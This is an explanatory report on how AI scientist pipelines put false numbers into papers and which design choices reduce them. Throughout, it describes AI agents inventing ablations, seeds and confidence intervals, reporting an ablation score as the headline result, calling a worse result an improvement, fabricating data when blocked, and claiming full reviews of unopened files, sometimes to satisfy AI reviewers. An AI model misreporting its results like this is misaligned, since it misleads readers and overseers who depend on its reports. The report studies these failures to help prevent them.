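# How the writing stage of AI scientist pipelines causes and prevents fabricated numbers

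## How an AI scientist pipeline turns experiments into numbers on a page

An AI scientist pipeline uses language models to propose a research idea, run experiments and write a paper about them. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of these pipelines do machine learning research, where the experiments are programs and the whole study can take place on a computer. The best known is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and that one scored above the average acceptance threshold.

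The writing stage of an AI scientist pipeline covers the steps that turn recorded results into the paper's text, tables and captions, including later revisions. In many designs, a language model types the numbers into the paper from an account of the results, sometimes one that another model wrote. A reader who sees an accuracy of 84.3 in a table can't tell from the table whether a program ran and produced that number. Depending on its design, the writing stage can let false numbers into the paper or keep them out.

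### The stages and the files between them

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides the process into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. Lu and colleagues divide it into four phases, the last of which is an automated review of the finished paper. For tracing a number, the files that each step leaves for the next matter more than the names of the steps.

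A model first proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and execute programs, turns the plan into experiment code. Running the code produces raw result files, such as logs or JSON and CSV files, which hold the scores along with details the paper doesn't need, such as warnings, loading times and the training error at individual steps. These files can be very long, so many pipelines next produce a shorter result summary, often written by a model. In The AI Scientist, for instance, the model takes notes after each experiment in the style of an experimental journal. The model then drafts the paper by filling in an outline or template that sets its sections and tables. The AI Scientist does this section by section, from its notes and plots. In many pipelines a reviewer, usually another model, then comments on the draft and the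 writer revises it.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, built a deliberately simple pipeline with hand-overs that are easy to see. Six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled ideas, hypotheses, experiment plans, evaluation of the output, revision and the paper outline. They passed each other files through one shared folder: an idea note, a list of hypotheses, a plan, code, code logs and an outline. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments and later expanded the outline into a full paper. Each agent saw what the folder contained and chose which files to open. The folder could hold both a log from the experiment code and a model's report on the same run, so an agent could base its next step on either.

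### Terms for experiments and for numbers

A run is one execution of the experiment code with fixed settings. A seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator, and two runs that differ only in their seed usually get slightly different scores. A baseline is the existing method that the researcher compares with the new one. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a method to find out how much that component contributes. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far the scores spread around the mean. To calculate it, one adds up the squares of each score's distance from the mean, divides by one less than the number of scores, and takes the square root.

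In this report, a fabricated number is any reported result that the work does not support. An invented number is one that no experiment produced. A misattributed number came from an experiment, but the paper reports it for the wrong run, metric, model or dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines this kind of error in papers by AI research agents.

A typed number is one the model writes as ordinary text, and an inserted number is one a program copies into the paper from a result file. Typed numbers can be correct, but they lack provenance (a recorded path from the number back to the run and the code that produced it) unless somebody adds it.

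### Three seeds, one baseline and a table with eight numbers

Suppose a pipeline tests a new training method on an image dataset, dataset A, and measures accuracy in percent. It runs the method with three seeds and gets 83.9, 84.3 and 84.7. The mean is 252.9 / 3 = 84.3. The distances from the mean are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, their squares add up to 0.32, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.32 / 2, which is 0.4. The pipeline also runs the baseline once and gets 82.1. The new method's mean is 2.2 points higher.

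The result summary reads, "The new method is about 2 points better than the baseline." This is true and adequate as a note to oneself, but the results table in the paper template has spaces for eight numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for both the new method and the baseline on dataset A and on a second dataset, B.

| Number in the template | In the raw result files | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
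| New method, dataset A, mean | 84.3, from three runs | No |
| New method, dataset A, standard deviation | 0.4, from three runs | No |
| Baseline, dataset A, mean | 82.1, from a single run | No |
| Baseline, dataset A, standard deviation | Nowhere: one run has no spread | No |
| New method, dataset B, mean and standard deviation | Nowhere: no run took place | No |
| Baseline, dataset B, mean and standard deviation | Nowhere: no run took place | No |

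A writer with the raw result files can fill in three of the eight numbers. For the other five, it must leave a gap or send the pipeline back to run more experiments. A writer with only the summary can't fill in any of the eight, and can honestly report only a gain of roughly 2 points in the text.

If the writer is a language model and fills in the table anyway, it might invent 85.6 ± 0.3 for the new method and 83.5 ± 0.4 for the baseline on dataset A, with slightly lower figures on dataset B. These numbers look plausible, and the 2.1-point difference matches the summary, so a reviewer who compares the draft with the summary won't find an error.

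### Why a model writes a number where a program stops

If an ordinary program looks up the baseline's standard deviation on dataset B and the entry is missing, it halts with an error. A language model doesn't have to halt when a value is missing. It computes which continuations are likely, and in a results table the likely continuation after "Baseline" is a number of about the right size with one decimal place. The model could also write "Not run", but published tables contain far fewer examples of that.

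*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation, part of which concerns the initial training, when a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. The model learns regular patterns such as spelling well because they recur constantly, but it can't work out one-off facts from any pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false answers about a given kind of fact will be at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

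They also argue that the way developers score models rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would score better only when p exceeded L / (1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

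Kalai and colleagues studied factual questions, not results tables, so applying their findings to AI scientist pipelines is an inference, though a small one. The score of a run that finished an hour ago is not in the model's training text. If the summary also omits the score and the model opens no other file, it has no more to go on than when it is asked for a stranger's birthday.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested a situation like the one in the example. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2, were given small tables of results and asked to write a Results section with five findings. Two of the five required a quantity that the data did not contain, such as a p-value (a measure of statistical significance), a standard deviation between repeated tests or the hours of computing time. A script compared every number in the drafts with the supplied values and with simple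 arithmetic on them. Under an ordinary prompt, gpt-4o-mini invented a number for all 60 of the missing quantities and gpt-5.2 for 22 of 30 (73%). Neither model marked any gaps. When the models were instructed not to fabricate and to put a visible "TBD" placeholder wherever evidence was missing, gpt-4o-mini invented numbers for 16 of 60 (27%) and gpt-5.2 for none of 30.

Jha and colleagues rightly call these results preliminary. They created the data for the study, used only three scenarios, and tested two models from one company, both well behind the best of late 2026. The percentages are probably a poor guide to a current pipeline. The comparison within each model is more informative, because the data stayed the same and only the instructions changed. Much of the invention happened because the instructions asked for five findings and gave the model no acceptable way to report only three.

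### Where a number can go wrong

In the example above, a false number could enter the paper at any of six points.

1. The summary loses it. The files contain 84.3 and 0.4, the summary contains "about 2 points", and the writer makes up the rest.
2. The template demands it. The table has a column for dataset B, and no run on dataset B exists.
3. The writer picks it from the wrong run. It opens the result files, finds 84.7 and reports the best seed as the mean, or it takes a score from an earlier version of the code. The number is real but misattributed.
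4. The writer miscopies it, and 84.3 becomes 83.4.
5. The writer miscalculates. A gain of 2.2 points on 82.1 is a relative gain of 2.7%, and the draft announces a gain of "2.7 points".
6. Revision adds it. A reviewer complains that the paper has too few ablations, and the writer supplies one that nobody ran, as happened in the pipeline that *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes.

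Revision can also make a paper overstate its results even when the numbers are correct. Jha and colleagues gave the same two models a carefully hedged paragraph and its data, and asked them to make the paragraph more polished and compelling. Under an ordinary prompt, all 45 revisions added an unsupported number, added a superlative or removed a hedge. With rules against these changes, about 60% of revisions still made at least one of them. The detailed counts are of superlatives and hedges, so the experiment is better evidence about overstated claims than about altered numbers.

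No single remedy fixes all of these problems. Giving the writer the raw result files restores what the summary lost, but those files contain no score for dataset B. Inserting numbers by program prevents copying errors, though the program will still insert the wrong run's score if it points to the wrong file.

A number can also be false before the writing stage begins. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, has used research agents in its own work. Its *You and Your Research Agent* describes agents that generated synthetic data when a bug or a blocked download kept them from getting a final result. The result file then contains a number that no real experiment produced, and that number is still false when the writing stage copies it accurately.

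### What developers advise

Trehan and Chopra took four research ideas through their pipeline. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a venue that required AI systems as first authors. The models' outputs repeatedly described obvious failures as successes. One output described the hypothesis as validated and the new method as matching the baseline. However, the measured error was exactly zero because the experiment had used only a dummy reward signal, and the baseline scored less than a tenth of its published value. Trehan and Chopra traced such mistakes to the evaluating model's reliance on report files from the experiment stage instead of the raw logs.

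They therefore advise developers, under the heading "Verify Everything", to evaluate results from raw data and not from a model's interpretation of them. Either a program should read the logs, metrics and original outputs, or, if a model does the evaluating, its instructions should restrict it to those outputs and rule out summaries and reports. They also advise developers to "Log Everything", since nobody can check a metric that the code never recorded. In addition, they had Claude Code write a log of each working session, with decisions, reasons and the names of changed files. Such a log gives later agents a record of what happened, but any score in it is a model's summary and not raw data.

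This advice comes from experience, not from an experiment. Trehan and Chopra had only four ideas, did not vary the design systematically and identified the failures by observation. Goodfire's researchers report the same bias toward optimism, including an agent that described a mediocre score as "meaningful signal". They recommend having a second "critic" agent review the first one's work. Trehan and Chopra cite Goodfire, so the two accounts are not fully independent, though each group described its own runs.

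*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) provides stronger evidence for keeping complete logs. It tested whether a model could detect methodological faults, such as data leakage and selective reporting, in the output of AI scientist systems. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Given the logs, intermediate outputs and code as well, it was right 81.5% of the time. These faults concern how a system conducts a study rather than whether its reported numbers match its result files, but both kinds of error are hidden from someone who reads only the paper.

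Some pipelines from October 2026 have this advice built in. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) can add to its records but not rewrite them, and a single command regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling a model. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents Sakana AI's newest system, which gives the writer both a summary and the raw outputs. Quantitative claims must trace back to the outputs, and the summary is used only for interpretation. The writer also maps claims to their sources, and a separate agent audits the draft against the data. Even so, before submitting a paper they had written with a development version, the researchers themselves checked that its tables and figures matched the code's output. They also changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a competitor to say that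 it performs on par.

A model with access to the raw files may not read them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of test runs. In most of those runs, the agent's final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the omission.

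## The AI Scientist and AI Scientist-v2: writing from notes and stage summaries

Sakana AI and its collaborators have released two versions of The AI Scientist. In both, a language model writes the numbers in the text and tables. In version 1 (2024), the model works from notes on a handful of experiments, and researchers have found it inventing results that were not in the notes. In version 2 (2025), it works from summaries of a much larger search, with scores for many variants of the same method. There, researchers have found it reporting a real score from the wrong run.

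### Version 1: notes, plots and a blank paper

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the system a small working program to start from, such as code that trains a language model on the works of Shakespeare. They also supplied the program's baseline results and a paper template with section headings, written in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most machine learning papers. A language model edited the program through Aider, an open-source coding assistant, and could run up to five experiments. If a run crashed or took too long, the model received the error message and had up to four attempts.

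After each experiment, the model received the results and wrote notes on them in a text file. At the end, it edited a plotting script and added a description of each plot to the same file. The prompt for this step included a warning that somebody else would later use the notes to write a report. Version 1 could not process images, so when writing the paper, the model had only these descriptions of the plots.

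The model then filled in the template section by section, from the introduction to the conclusion. For each section, it was given the notes, the plots and the sections it had already written. It revised each section once right after drafting it and again when the whole draft was complete. Lu and colleagues intended the notes and saved figures to contain everything the model needed to write the paper.

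Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the resulting papers, on diffusion models. The main numbers in its results table matched the experimental logs, correctly rounded to three decimal places. The model had also correctly calculated that an error measure fell by 12.8% on one dataset, from 0.989 to 0.862. But the paper listed V100 graphics processors, when the experiments had run on H100s. The model had not been given the hardware details and made them up. It also guessed the version of a software library. Lu and colleagues chose this paper as an illustration, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

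The paper also contained an error that comparing its numbers with the logs would not reveal. On another dataset, the error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the writer called this a "3.3% improvement". The scores and the percentage are correct, but a higher error is a worse result. Lu and colleagues report that the model had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. It also sometimes changed the metric mid-project and then compared the new scores with a baseline measured using the old metric.

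### The invented ablation table and the instruction against it

An early version of the writing prompt required every paper to include ablation studies and confidence intervals. When the system lacked the computing budget for the extra experiments, the writer sometimes invented an entire table of ablations. The starting programs could leave similar gaps. The one for language modelling used three seeds on the Shakespeare text but only one on each of its two other datasets, so the writer had no spread across seeds to report for those two.

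Lu and colleagues write that they resolved the problem by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed. The public code of version 1 contains several such instructions. In the Results section, the model should include only results that have "actually been run and saved in the logs", and should report confidence intervals and ablations only if they exist. The list of errors to correct in revision includes numbers that do not come from experiments and logs. When describing the experimental setup, the model should not imagine unknown hardware details.

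Making the request for ablations conditional removes one reason to invent a number, because a paper without them now satisfies the prompt. But the revision prompts in version 1 forbid placeholders and tell the model to make each section complete, whereas Jha and colleagues told their models to mark each gap with a placeholder. The model can therefore omit a result it doesn't have, but it has no approved way to tell the reader that the result is missing.

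All of this relies on the model following its instructions. The code of version 1 checks for citations without a bibliography entry, figures without an image file, and repeated figures or headings, and it returns LaTeX errors to the model for correction. But no program checks whether a reported accuracy is made up. The automated reviewer can't compare the numbers with the logs either, because it receives only the text of the finished PDF.

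Lu and colleagues describe invented results as rare, but they give no counts from before or after the new instruction. They report that the system still frequently made up facts it had not been given, such as the hardware used, and they advise readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an outside evaluation that ran version 1, found hallucinated numerical results in the system's manuscripts. It also found that the system could present micro-batching, an established technique, as a new idea. The released version used in the evaluation presumably already had the instruction against unobserved results. If so, the instruction did not keep out every invented number. However, a finished manuscript alone does not show whether the writer made up a false number or copied it accurately from a mistaken note. The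 evaluation is now mainly of historical interest, because both the system and the models behind it have changed a great deal.

### Version 2: a tree of experiments and summaries of its stages

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a starting program and replaced the single sequence of experiments with a tree search. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, plan, scores, plots and a model's comments. The system runs several nodes at once, then repairs those that failed or tries to improve those that worked.

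The search has four stages. The system builds a working prototype, tunes settings such as the learning rate, carries out the main research plan and finally runs ablations. At the end of each stage, a model selects the best node, and the next stage starts from it. The model judges nodes by their scores, how the training went and how good the plots look.

Version 2 simplified the writing stage. A model generates the whole paper in a single pass and a reasoning model then revises it, whereas version 1 filled in a template section by section. But the source material became harder to use correctly. Version 1 produced notes on at most five runs of one evolving program, while version 2 can produce scores for many programs, some of which differ by a single component. Only some of those scores belong to the method that the paper proposes.

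The writer gets these scores through summaries. *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, a walkthrough of the public code by the newsletter codepointer, quotes a plotting-step prompt that lists three summary files: baseline, research and ablation. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that audited papers from five research systems, describes the writer as receiving summaries from all four stages. In both accounts, the system passes on the ablation results together with the main ones.

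### Stronger protection for figures than for tables

Version 2 has safeguards that do not depend on an instruction to the writer, and the most effective ones apply to figures. The experiment code saves its scores in data files, and the plotting model receives the file paths and must write a script that loads the data. Before the model writes this script, a program removes the headline scores from the summaries it sees. Code therefore normally copies the values from the data files into the figure, much as it does with an inserted number.

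codepointer argues that a model cannot rewrite numbers it cannot read. That is a good argument about altered numbers and a weaker one about invented ones. A plotting script can contain values that the model typed into it. The prompt also allows the script to use data copied from the summaries, and against made-up data it has only an instruction not to hallucinate.

To guard against lucky results, the system also reruns the selected code after each main stage with different seeds, three by default, and a script calculates the mean and standard deviation. Yamada and colleagues introduced these repeat runs for rigour and reproducibility. The repeat runs prevent a single lucky run from being the only evidence for a method, but they do not force the writer to report the mean.

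Once the paper exists as a PDF, the code cuts out each figure and sends it to a vision-language model. The model checks whether the figure matches its caption and the passages that mention it, so it can catch a caption that belongs to a different plot. It doesn't catch every inaccurate caption, and Yamada and colleagues found some in the paper that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold.

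Numbers in the text and tables have much weaker protection. According to codepointer's walkthrough, the writing loop checks page limits, LaTeX errors and unused or invalid figures, and has a model reflect on the finished PDF. None of these checks compares a score the model wrote with the data file of the run it supposedly describes. Codepointer credits version 2's design with keeping the model from fabricating numbers, but that claim is too generous for tables.

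### How an ablation score became the headline result

The audit by Meng and colleagues included 15 papers that version 2 wrote about computer systems problems. For the 12 papers with a score that should not depend on the hardware, they reran the submitted code and compared its score with the one in the paper. The scores matched for 5 papers. For 4 of the other 7, they traced the paper's score to a run from a different stage of the search than the submitted code.

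The clearest case comes from Prism, a task in which a program must distribute language models across graphics processors. Higher scores are better, and the published solution by human experts scores 21.89. The error arose in these steps.

1. The search tried many placement programs, and the pipeline selected one as its solution. This program scores 22.79.
2. In the ablation stage, the run labelled "Ablate KVPR-Aware Initialization", which altered how the program chooses its starting point, scored 25.39.
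3. The pipeline recorded that score in the ablation summary.
4. The writer received this summary together with those from the other stages.
5. It reported 25.39 as the result of the paper.

The reported score is 11.4% higher than the selected code's score. The selected code improves on the human solution by 0.90 points, but the paper implies an improvement of 3.50 points, almost four times as much.

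An experiment did produce 25.39, but the writer attached it to the selected solution, so the number is misattributed rather than invented. It would have been correct in an ablation table under the right label, and quite informative, because a variant that beats the chosen method is a reason to reconsider the method.

The instruction that Lu and colleagues added to version 1 would not prevent this error, because the writer in the Prism case did restrict itself to an observed result. Repeating the selected code with other seeds would not help either, since the writer took its number from elsewhere. A program that searched the result files for 25.39 would find it and approve the sentence. To catch the error, a check must identify which run the sentence describes and compare the number with that run's score.

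Version 1's invented ablations and the Prism score need different remedies. In version 1, the writer did not have a result that the prompt required. The writer of the Prism paper had the right result along with several wrong ones, and nothing in the pipeline ensured that the headline score came from the selected code.

### The other six failures

The table lists all seven papers whose score did not reproduce. The seed number only distinguishes the three papers on the same task.

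| Task | Paper compared with the new run | Source of the reported number |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, seed 1 | 25.39 against 22.79 | An ablation run |
| Prism, seed 2 | −4.7% | A run from another stage |
| Cloudcast, seed 0 | +56% | A run from another stage |
| Transaction scheduling, seed 2 | +17% | A run from another stage |
| Prism, seed 0 | 26.26 against 22.34 | The submitted code with tuned settings |
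| One further paper | Not itemised | The submitted code with tuned settings |
| Cloudcast, seed 1 | Not comparable | A different metric |

Meng and colleagues call the four errors across stages cherry-picking and write that the model selects the most favourable score available. That description fits the Prism paper with 25.39 and the paper on transaction scheduling (ordering database operations so that they finish sooner), but not the other Prism paper, which reports a score 4.7% below what its code achieves.

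The Cloudcast gap is harder to interpret because the audit gives it only as a percentage. The task is to send data between cloud regions cheaply, so a lower cost is better, but the evaluator also produces a combined score. If the percentage refers to cost, the paper made its own method look 56% more expensive than it was.

A simpler explanation for all four cases is that the writer chose from several similar scores without a reliable link between each score and the code that produced it. A bias toward favorable results may well have influenced some of the choices, as it did when the writer in version 1 described a worse result as an improvement. Four papers are too few to separate the two causes. The difference matters for design because telling the writer to report results modestly might reduce flattering errors but would leave it just as likely to pick a score that is too low.

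The three remaining failures had causes other than a mix-up between stages. In two of them, the submitted program contained a loop that searched for good settings before solving the task. The loop ran only if a particular environment variable, a setting outside the program that the program can read, was absent. The variable was absent during the original search but present during the auditors' test, so in the test the program skipped the loop and used its default settings. In the Prism case, this lowered the score from 26.26 to 22.34.

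The writer had thus reported a score that the submitted code did achieve under the earlier conditions. A reader who runs the code and gets 22.34 can still fairly complain, but the fault lies in the experiment code and its environment, since a writing stage that copied every score perfectly would have produced the same paper.

In the last failure, the paper on Cloudcast gave the cost of a transfer in dollars, but the evaluator returned its combined score. The two numbers measure different things, so the paper's headline result cannot be compared with the benchmark, and the mismatch does not show that the dollar figure was false.

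### How far the audit applies to the original system

Yamada and colleagues built version 2 for machine learning experiments, and Meng and colleagues had to adapt it heavily to their benchmark. At first, most runs trained neural networks instead of improving the programs in the task. Meng and colleagues rewrote the goals of all four stages and changed the prompts in 14 places. In total, they modified or created 16 source files. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout, while the public code defaults to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the search and OpenAI's o1-preview for the writing.

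One of the auditors' changes affects the comparison of scores. The original system lets a model choose the best node. The auditors added a program that selects the node with the highest score, and they took the submitted code from that node, but the writer still worked from the node the model had chosen. The two nodes contained different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the auditors did not regenerate the papers after discovering this. A paper could therefore report the score of the algorithm it described and still fail, because the submitted code was a different algorithm.

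The audit's descriptions of the selection also conflict. According to the account of the adaptation, the added program chooses from all four stages, so it should have preferred a run that scored 25.39 to one that scored 22.79. According to the analysis of the failures, the best node comes only from the first two stages, which fits the Prism scores much better. This leaves some doubt about how the pipeline arrived at the code the auditors tested.

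Meng and colleagues consider the score check valid for version 2 despite the adaptation, but they exclude the system from comparisons on two other checks. Their trace of the Prism score is good evidence that a number from the ablation summary can become a paper's headline result. The figure of 4 in 12 is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when version 2 runs as its developers intended. Such a run usually has no separate program to submit, and the question is whether the paper gives the right score for the method it describes.

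The audit also could not test the safeguards for figures. The adapted system stored its summaries in one folder while the plotting code looked in another, so the plotting model received no data and none of the 15 papers contained a figure.

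## Jr. AI Scientist: invented ablations and what reduced them

In version 1 of The AI Scientist, the model invented ablations because the writing prompt called for them. In Jr. AI Scientist, which a University of Tokyo team built on version 2 in 2025, AI reviewers asked for ablations in their comments on a draft. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes how these comments led to invented results and what the developers did about it. It also reprints three of the system's papers with the developers' margin notes, which point out many of the remaining errors line by line.

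### From a published paper to a draft

Jr. AI Scientist tries to improve on a published paper, starting with the paper, its LaTeX source and its code. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, implements an idea and keeps changing the program until it beats the published method. It then writes code for ablations that either alter a component or vary a setting.

The developers chose three papers to extend. LoCoOp and GL-MCM detect out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the classes a system is supposed to recognise. Min-K%++ estimates whether a text was part of a language model's training data.

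Claude Code also does most of the writing. It receives:

- a conference template and a file of writing instructions
- the LaTeX source and code of the published paper
- the code of the new method
- four JSON summaries, in the style of version 2, covering the baseline, the new method and the two kinds of ablation
- two LaTeX tables that a program makes from the ablation summaries
- the plots, with descriptions by a vision-language model

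At first the agent wrote the whole paper in one pass, as in version 2, but the method section was weak. The developers therefore split the writing into steps. The agent collects references, writes the method section from the code, outlines the paper and drafts the rest. It then rewrites the related work section and checks the citations.

Three rounds of revision follow, each with four steps. The agent first checks the draft's logic and its agreement with the results, then corrects the formatting. Next, a vision-language model comments on the figures. Finally, the AI reviewers from versions 1 and 2 of The AI Scientist, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, assess the paper on the review form of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agent revises the paper after each kind of feedback and shortens it to about eight pages at the end.

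### How a request for ablations produced false ones

The developers describe a recurring sequence:

1. The agent drafts a paper with the results it has.
2. An AI reviewer comments that the ablation studies are insufficient.
3. The agent has to revise the paper, but the experiments are over and the revision stage has no step for running new ones.
4. The agent adds ablations that never took place.
5. The review score rises.

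The agent had no honest way to satisfy the comment, because the paper would still lack the experiments whether the agent admitted the weakness or left it in place. An invented ablation removed the complaint, and the reviewer had only the paper, so it could not tell that the ablation was invented. Almost any plausible table could therefore earn credit, whereas in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, a guess earns a point only if it is right.

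The developers don't describe training the agent on review scores, so it need not have been pursuing a higher score. The review comment alone may have been enough to prompt the invention, since it named missing text that the agent could write. The score matters more when someone chooses among drafts, because keeping the highest-rated draft risks keeping the one with the most convincing inventions.

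This nearly happened with LoCoOp. The developers generated 18 papers, six for each baseline, and rated them with DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers. The average was 5.30 out of 10. The LoCoOp paper they released scored 6. Two others scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the developers found more hallucinated numbers and claims in them. A higher score can therefore go with less reliable numbers, though two papers don't establish that fabrication generally raises scores, and the developers' own choices mostly agreed with DeepReviewer's. *BadScientist* (2025) studies this weakness in model reviewers by having one agent write fabricated papers and several models review them.

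Some newer systems can run more experiments during revision, which gives the writer a legitimate way to answer a request for ablations. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a "Rebuttal Agent" runs extra experiments after a simulated review and uses the results to improve the draft. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that its system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out. But an invented ablation can also resolve a complaint, so this count does not by itself show that the new results are real.

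### A ban on invention and better summaries

Jr. AI Scientist tried two remedies. The first was an instruction in the revision prompt: "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." It applies when a comment calls for a new experiment or for a comparison with data the agent doesn't have.

The prompt instead tells the agent to first try to present the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice, and only as a last resort to acknowledge that the suggestion is valid but outside the study's scope. A separate instruction file forbids a limitations section. Unlike the agent in version 1, this one has an approved way to respond to a missing result, but the preferred response may leave readers unaware that anything is missing.

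The second remedy was to give the agent a structured, easy-to-parse summary that described each experimental setting and its results in detail. The developers found this particularly important because, even with the ban in place, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments.

Better summaries plausibly help when a reviewer asks for an ablation that the system ran but the draft omits, because the agent can find the real result and add it. If the agent has only a score with an unclear label, it has to guess what the experiment was. Better summaries don't help when the requested experiment never ran, because there is no result to add.

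The printed prompts contain another measure, which the developers don't count among the remedies. When the agent checks its own draft for consistency, it must not suggest new experiments or comparisons. This removes the demand for missing results from one part of the revision, though the developers describe no such restriction for the GPT-4o reviewers. The same prompt instructs the agent to look for falsified results by comparing the draft with the summaries but, less helpfully, also to make overstated claims more compelling instead of flagging them.

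The evidence for the two remedies is the developers' own observations. They evidently saw the ban fail when the agent had too little information, but they give no error rates before or after either change. They also don't report what happened when the agent had detailed summaries but no ban. Their view that the summaries mattered more draws on repeated use of the system, but it could also reflect other changes they made during development.

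### Correct digits under the wrong label

The program that converts the ablation summaries into LaTeX tables saves the agent from retyping each score. The developers report that this significantly reduced copying errors, but again give no counts. Other pipelines go further and use a program to insert every result in a paper. The agent in Jr. AI Scientist can still edit the tables, and its instructions allow it to change the rounding and reword the labels, but not to alter the values.

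This prevents wrong numbers better than it prevents wrong descriptions of the runs that produced them. For example, the extension of LoCoOp gives some parts of the training objective a high weight early in training and a lower one later. Its ablation table lists a score of 92.1% "w/o Adaptive Scheduling", compared with 93.0% for the full method. According to the text, this run kept the weights fixed at 0.25, but it actually reversed the schedule, starting with low weights and ending with high ones.

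The 92.1% is therefore misattributed, and the error changes the conclusion. The paper claims that changing the weights works better than leaving them alone, but the experiment shows only that the reversed schedule did 0.9 points worse. As with the Prism score, a program that compared only the digits would find no error.

The formatting can also mislead. The GL-MCM extension reports how often its detector mistakes an unfamiliar image for a familiar one when set to accept 95% of familiar images. The table bolds the full method's 29.75% as the best result, although a variant in the same table has a lower error rate of 29.25%. The text describes the variant's performance as slightly lower, which is true of the table's other metric but not of this one.

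### What remained in the three released papers

The developers checked the three released papers against the code and experimental results. Despite the ban, two of them, the extensions of LoCoOp and GL-MCM, described auxiliary experiments that never took place. The table lists these and some related errors from the developers' margin notes.

| Extended paper | What the new paper reports | What the developers found |
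|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | An additional test using GL-MCM's scoring method | No such test took place |
| LoCoOp | Averages over three seeds, significance tests and confidence intervals | The experiment ran only once |
| GL-MCM | Two alternative scoring formulas perform about equally well | No results exist for this comparison |
| GL-MCM | Removing "spatial correlation" makes no difference | The full method never used it |
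| Min-K%++ | The new method beats the baseline at every value of a setting called k | No baseline results exist for the different values of k |

The invented statistics in the LoCoOp paper are especially convincing. It reports a 95% confidence interval for the improvement on each of four datasets. On one of them, the detection score rose from 92.5% to 95.4%, a gain of 2.9 points, and the invented interval runs from 2.7 to 3.1. All four intervals contain the gains calculated from the main results table, although a single run can't yield confidence intervals like these.

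Reviewers had asked for this kind of evidence. The developers had submitted a LoCoOp paper from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, where two of the three AI reviewers criticised it for relying on a single run and lacking error bars. The later paper claims three seeds and gives confidence intervals. Those reviews may have prompted the change, but the developers don't say that the agent saw them, and the GPT-4o reviewers could easily have made the same complaint during revision.

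The GL-MCM paper states without data that two ways of weighting parts of an image achieve similar results, with one "marginally better" on some tasks. It refers the reader to an appendix for the comparison, but the appendix is empty. Because the passage contains no invented score, a program that only checks numbers would miss the unsupported claim.

The "spatial correlation" result is a different kind of error, in which the writer misinterpreted the result of an ineffective experiment. The scores are identical because both runs used the same method, but the paper concludes that its other components already capture the relevant spatial structure.

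The developers note that the inventions appear in ablations and analyses, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results. The invented experiments do appear there, but the false claim of three seeds also affects the main results. The scores in the LoCoOp table are real, but the paper presents single measurements as averages, which makes them look more statistically certain than they are. The paper also says that training used 16 images per class, which a margin note corrects to one.

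Many of these errors concern experiments for which the agent had no result to copy. That fits the explanation of why better summaries help and where they stop helping, although three papers are too few to test it. One of the developers, who knew the baseline paper well, chose these three as the best of the 18 after examining the generated papers, results and code. The other 15 probably contain more errors, but the developers don't publish an error rate for the full set.

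### PaperClaw's prompts against fabrication

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperClaw, a later University of Tokyo system that also relies partly on prompts. Users can choose among four ways of testing a hypothesis. In three, an agent writes and runs real code on the local machine, on a remote one or through an external coding agent. In the fourth, the SIMULATED mode, a model narrates plausible results "under strict anti-fabrication prompts" without running an experiment.

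In this mode, a ban on fabrication conflicts with the task, because the model's results are invented numbers if a paper presents them as measurements, however carefully they are worded. Ye and colleagues intend the mode for demonstrations and developing ideas, where this may do no harm, and they state that PaperClaw's papers report only results from experiments that ran. But all four modes feed the same research loop, and Ye and colleagues describe no check that would keep simulated results out of a paper. They list replacing simulation with execution everywhere as remaining work.

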